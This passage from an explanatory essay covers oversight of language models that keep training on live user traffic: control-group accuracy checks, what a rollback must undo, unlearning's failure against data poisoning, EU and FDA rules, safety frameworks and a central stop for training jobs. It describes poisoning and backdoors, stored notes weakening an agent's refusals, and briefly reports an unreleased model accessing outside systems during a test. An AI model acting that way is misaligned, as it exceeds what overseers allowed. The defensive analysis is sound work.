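Let $a(M,Q)$ be the accuracy of model $M$ on queries $Q$. The live model is $L$, the frozen model is $F$, and $Q_L$ and $Q_F$ are the queries from their users. The difference in accuracy between the two groups has two parts:

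$$a(L,Q_L)-a(F,Q_F)=\big[a(L,Q_F)-a(F,Q_F)\big]+\big[a(L,Q_L)-a(L,Q_F)\big].$$

The first bracket compares the models on the same queries, and the second compares the queries on the same model.

Suppose the frozen model answers 90 percent of programming queries and 60 percent of legal ones correctly, and its users ask equal numbers of each. Its accuracy is 75 percent. Training has left the live model at 90 percent on programming but lowered it to 56 percent on law. Many people with legal questions have left, so law makes up only a fifth of the live model's queries. Its accuracy on those queries is about 83 percent, which looks like a gain of 8 points. But on the frozen group's queries the live model scores only 73 percent, 2 points worse than the frozen model. The apparent gain comes from the change in queries, which added about 10 points.

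To calculate this, the provider would run the live model on the frozen group's queries without showing users its answers, and have reviewers judge samples of the answers. It should assign whole organisations to a group at random, because colleagues copy one another's prompts. The comparison becomes less reliable over time, since some users may leave as the frozen model ages, and those who remain still read text that the live model wrote. After an incident, the frozen group's queries would be a useful record, because the faulty checkpoints never answered those users.

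Jackson and colleagues document offline tests and A/B tests at Cursor, but they do not describe shadow runs or a group that stays on an old model. So both practices remain proposals for language models that train on live use.

### What a rollback has to undo

Loading older weights changes what users see, but other parts of the system can carry the fault back into the model.

One of these is the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. The widely used Adam optimiser follows a running average of recent gradients:

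$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t.$$

If the provider restores the weights but keeps $m$, the old average keeps moving the weights in the direction of the bad updates. Its remaining influence adds up to $0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 9$, so the restored model would move roughly as far as nine more bad updates would take it. The provider should load the optimiser state saved with the clean checkpoint or reset the average to zero.

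A moving KL reference also needs to be rolled back. If the training loop had copied a faulty model into the reference, the KL penalty would pull the restored model back toward the faulty one. Averaged checkpoints and cached votes can also reintroduce the fault.

Stored rollouts are more obviously dangerous. The server that Fallah and colleagues built can keep a rollout in use for dozens of updates, so after a rollback it would still be full of the bad model's responses. In their test, an outside verifier scored the responses, but in a label-free loop the bad model would have produced both the responses and the votes used to score them.

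The provider can discard those responses and keep the users' queries, but the queries can also carry the faulty checkpoint's errors, because later turns of a conversation include the model's earlier answers. If the checkpoint wrongly told a user that six people can sit around a circular table in 720 ways, the user's next message may build on that number, and the restored model will read both the answer and the message.

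Notes that the faulty model saved about its users create the same problem, because they enter the prompts of every later checkpoint, whatever its weights. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, stored strategies alone weakened a coding agent's refusals. The provider needs to know which checkpoint wrote each note so it can delete or review suspect notes.

Smaller models trained on the faulty model's answers also need replacing. Reading the training text may not show whether these models are safe, because text that looks harmless can still pass on hidden behavior.

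A rollback doesn't correct answers that people have already copied into reports, code they have merged or advice they have acted on. A provider with good records could still tell the people affected.

### Three days and fourteen checkpoints

Suppose hostile queries start entering training just after a release on Monday morning, and the provider notices the result on Thursday morning. With a release every five hours, the provider has served 14 new checkpoints by then. The table shows what is now suspect for the service with 10 million queries a day.

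| Suspect material | Amount | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, with their optimiser states | 14 | Restore the last clean set |
| Answers served | About 28 million | Warn users where the fault could do serious harm |
| Queries used in training | 30,000 | Filter before any reuse |
| Rollouts and their votes | 1.9 million | Discard |
| Notes and distilled models made since Monday | Depends on the service | Delete or rebuild |

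The provider must also find the last clean checkpoint. If a test detects the fault reliably and the fault persisted once it appeared, four tests are enough to find the first bad checkpoint among the 14. The provider tests a checkpoint in the middle, then one in the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on.

A gradual decline has no first bad checkpoint, and poisoned data may have entered training well before its effect was visible. Rolling back further than seems necessary loses some useful learning but gives a margin of safety. OpenAI's 2025 rollback of the GPT-4o update lacked this margin because the version it restored was already too sycophantic.

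All this requires the provider to have kept the old states. For a model with 100 billion weights, a typical full training state takes about 1.4 terabytes: 200 gigabytes for the weights used to answer queries, 400 for a more precise copy of them, and 800 for Adam's two running averages. Fourteen such states take about 20 terabytes, which is cheap for such a company to store.

### Reverting, retraining and unlearning

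Reverting to the old checkpoint is the quickest remedy and the easiest to check, because the provider already has test results for it. Reverting also removes three days of learning, both the useful and the harmful changes.

Retraining from the clean checkpoint can recover some of that. A label-free loop is well suited to this, because it can sample new rollouts for the old queries and hold the votes again, whereas user reactions refer to answers that the faulty model gave. New queries keep arriving during the repair. If the backlog is $T$ days and retraining runs $s$ times as fast as the original loop, catching up takes

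$$\frac{T}{s-1}$$

days. A three-day backlog takes one day at four times the speed.

The filter is the weak point. If 2,500 of the attacker's queries reached training and the filter catches 90 percent of them, 250 remain, which is as many poisoned documents as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Their attack worked differently, so the comparison suggests only that a filter that catches most poisoned queries may still miss too many. The provider should run the retrained model through the test that exposed the fault and through new versions of that test.

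Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. If $A(D)$ is the model trained on data $D$, and $S$ is the data to remove, the aim is to turn $A(D)$ into a model indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S)$. Many methods briefly fine-tune the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted data while preserving its other abilities.

The provider can't simply subtract Monday's updates, because Tuesday's updates started from the weights that Monday's had changed. In a label-free loop, Tuesday's training also rewarded the answers that won a majority vote among the changed model's own outputs. Once hostile queries have made a false answer the majority, training on honest users' queries reinforces it. The provider would therefore have to remove some honest queries too, and could identify them only by repeating the votes with a clean model, which is most of the work of retraining.

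In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether models can recover facts after unlearning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about others that the first set did not reveal. The models regained 88 percent of their accuracy from before unlearning. These facts came from the models' original training. Deeb and Roger suggest that information from a later fine-tuning stage is easier to remove, and a provider's recent updates are closer to that case. However, a live loop keeps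 training on related queries, which might revive the unwanted behaviour much as the fine-tuning revived the facts.

A provider that compresses its models should test the compressed version. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that, with unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, models kept an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they should have forgotten. After the weights were compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, the models kept 83 percent.

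Exact removal is possible if the provider prepares for it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that removing an example requires retraining only the model that saw it. Separate adapters for each customer offer a similar guarantee, as long as no adapter's output is used to train another. For shared weights, the sensible course is to revert to a clean checkpoint at once and retrain afterwards. If no clean checkpoint exists, unlearning could at most serve as a stopgap.

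### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loop with suitable measures. Article 15(5) requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the wording on feedback loops.

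The amendments changed the start date of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 15(4) does not cover a general chatbot unless someone intends it for a high-risk use.

The wording clearly fits the loop in which users repeat a model's mistakes in their next questions, because the model's outputs then influence its inputs. It fits pseudo-labels less well, because a pseudo-label is an output that becomes a training target, and the Act defines input data separately from training data. A court or regulator might still read the article broadly, since its evident purpose is to stop a system from reinforcing its own errors.

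The Act also lets providers get changes approved in advance. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Osborne Clarke's text defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) of the original Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

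A provider could use this exemption by specifying in advance its update procedure and limits such as a minimum accuracy in each language. It could not list what the model will learn, because that depends on future queries and votes. The limits would therefore provide most of the protection, and a checkpoint outside them could count as a substantial modification.

Articles 17 and 20 are also relevant to rollback. Article 17 requires providers to have written procedures for managing modifications and for testing before, during and after development. If a provider has reason to think a system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform the businesses using it where applicable.

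Article 19 requires providers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. After an incident, a provider would therefore have to move suspect logs out of the training program's reach instead of deleting them. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the risks from systems that keep learning as a reason to monitor products after release.

Under Article 25, a business that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system stays high-risk. This could matter for a customer that directs the training of its own adapter.

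### The code for general-purpose models

The largest chatbots come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that its provider trains further is still the same model, so an update does not create a new set of duties.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these rules. Under its safety chapter, which covers models that pose systemic risks, signatories must report to the Commission's AI Office on why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before the changed model reaches the market.

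OpenAI commits to reconsidering at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A model updated every five hours would produce about 876 checkpoints in that time. Each checkpoint might differ too little from the last to count as a material change, even if the total change is large. A provider could detect the total change by comparing every checkpoint with the model in its latest report.

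### Approval in advance for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer of an AI-based medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each one.

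The FDA first completed its guidance on predetermined change control plans on 4 December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024). The current version dates from 18 August 2025 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

Such a plan can allow frequent updates because the manufacturer commits to the tests before it sees the results. A label-free loop could produce the updates without labeled training data, but validating a diagnostic tool normally requires cases with known diagnoses, so the manufacturer would still need labels for each release. The guidance covers only medical devices, so a general chatbot's provider would have such a plan only if it adopted one voluntarily.

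### Company frameworks and constant updates

AI companies also have safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists timelines for testing as one element of these policies and gives tests before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. Most of the detail concerns whether a new model has dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI withholds models with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks.

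A policy of this kind works best when a model has a clear release date. A loop that trains on live traffic releases a new checkpoint every few hours, and full testing by outside experts takes much longer. The company could run automatic evaluations on every checkpoint and reserve expert tests for larger changes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already combines automatic evaluations and expert tests for new models. Under the framework, OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions may invalidate that reasoning. Drift beyond a set limit in later checkpoints would fit well among those conditions, although the framework does not mention such a limit.

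The framework would still miss most of the faults that a label-free loop is likely to cause. It concerns severe risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. A model that slowly gets worse at law or flatters its users would normally fall far below that threshold. OpenAI's broader incident plan could cover such problems, since users and staff can submit reports under it.

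In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run that never ends has no natural point at which to require this documentation, so it would need an expiry date. OpenAI describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, as an aspiration.

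### A central stop for training jobs

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models in the research stage train without internet access and that OpenAI can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. A provider could still do label-free training in such an environment by copying user queries into it. But strangers would have written those queries, and the isolation would not stop the queries from influencing the updates.

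OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system used for the stop. The system tracks research jobs that run a model, including those that sample responses for training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. When monitoring finds a problem, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored permissions that have not yet expired. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all such requests until Control Room is working again.

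This is a documented practice for research jobs, and it would be useful in a live loop because label-free training constantly needs new rollouts. But a training program with a store of old rollouts can keep changing the weights without sampling anything, so the provider would have to stop that program too. Even then, the latest checkpoint would stay in service. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI uses a separate, more centralised system for the models it serves to customers, with its own procedure for taking them down. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day.

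### A compulsory wait

A more drastic proposal would prevent rapid releases. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait.

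At one checkpoint every five hours, a ten-day wait means the newest usable checkpoint is 48 versions behind the latest. A label-free loop could work with that delay, but Cursor's could not. However, the proposal covers a model family only once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. It might never cover a live loop whose checkpoints drift or decline without becoming more capable.

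The proposal also lets the auditor approve early use of a named checkpoint in an emergency, for instance to replace a model that is causing damage. A provider would not need this exception to roll back to a checkpoint that had already completed its waiting period.
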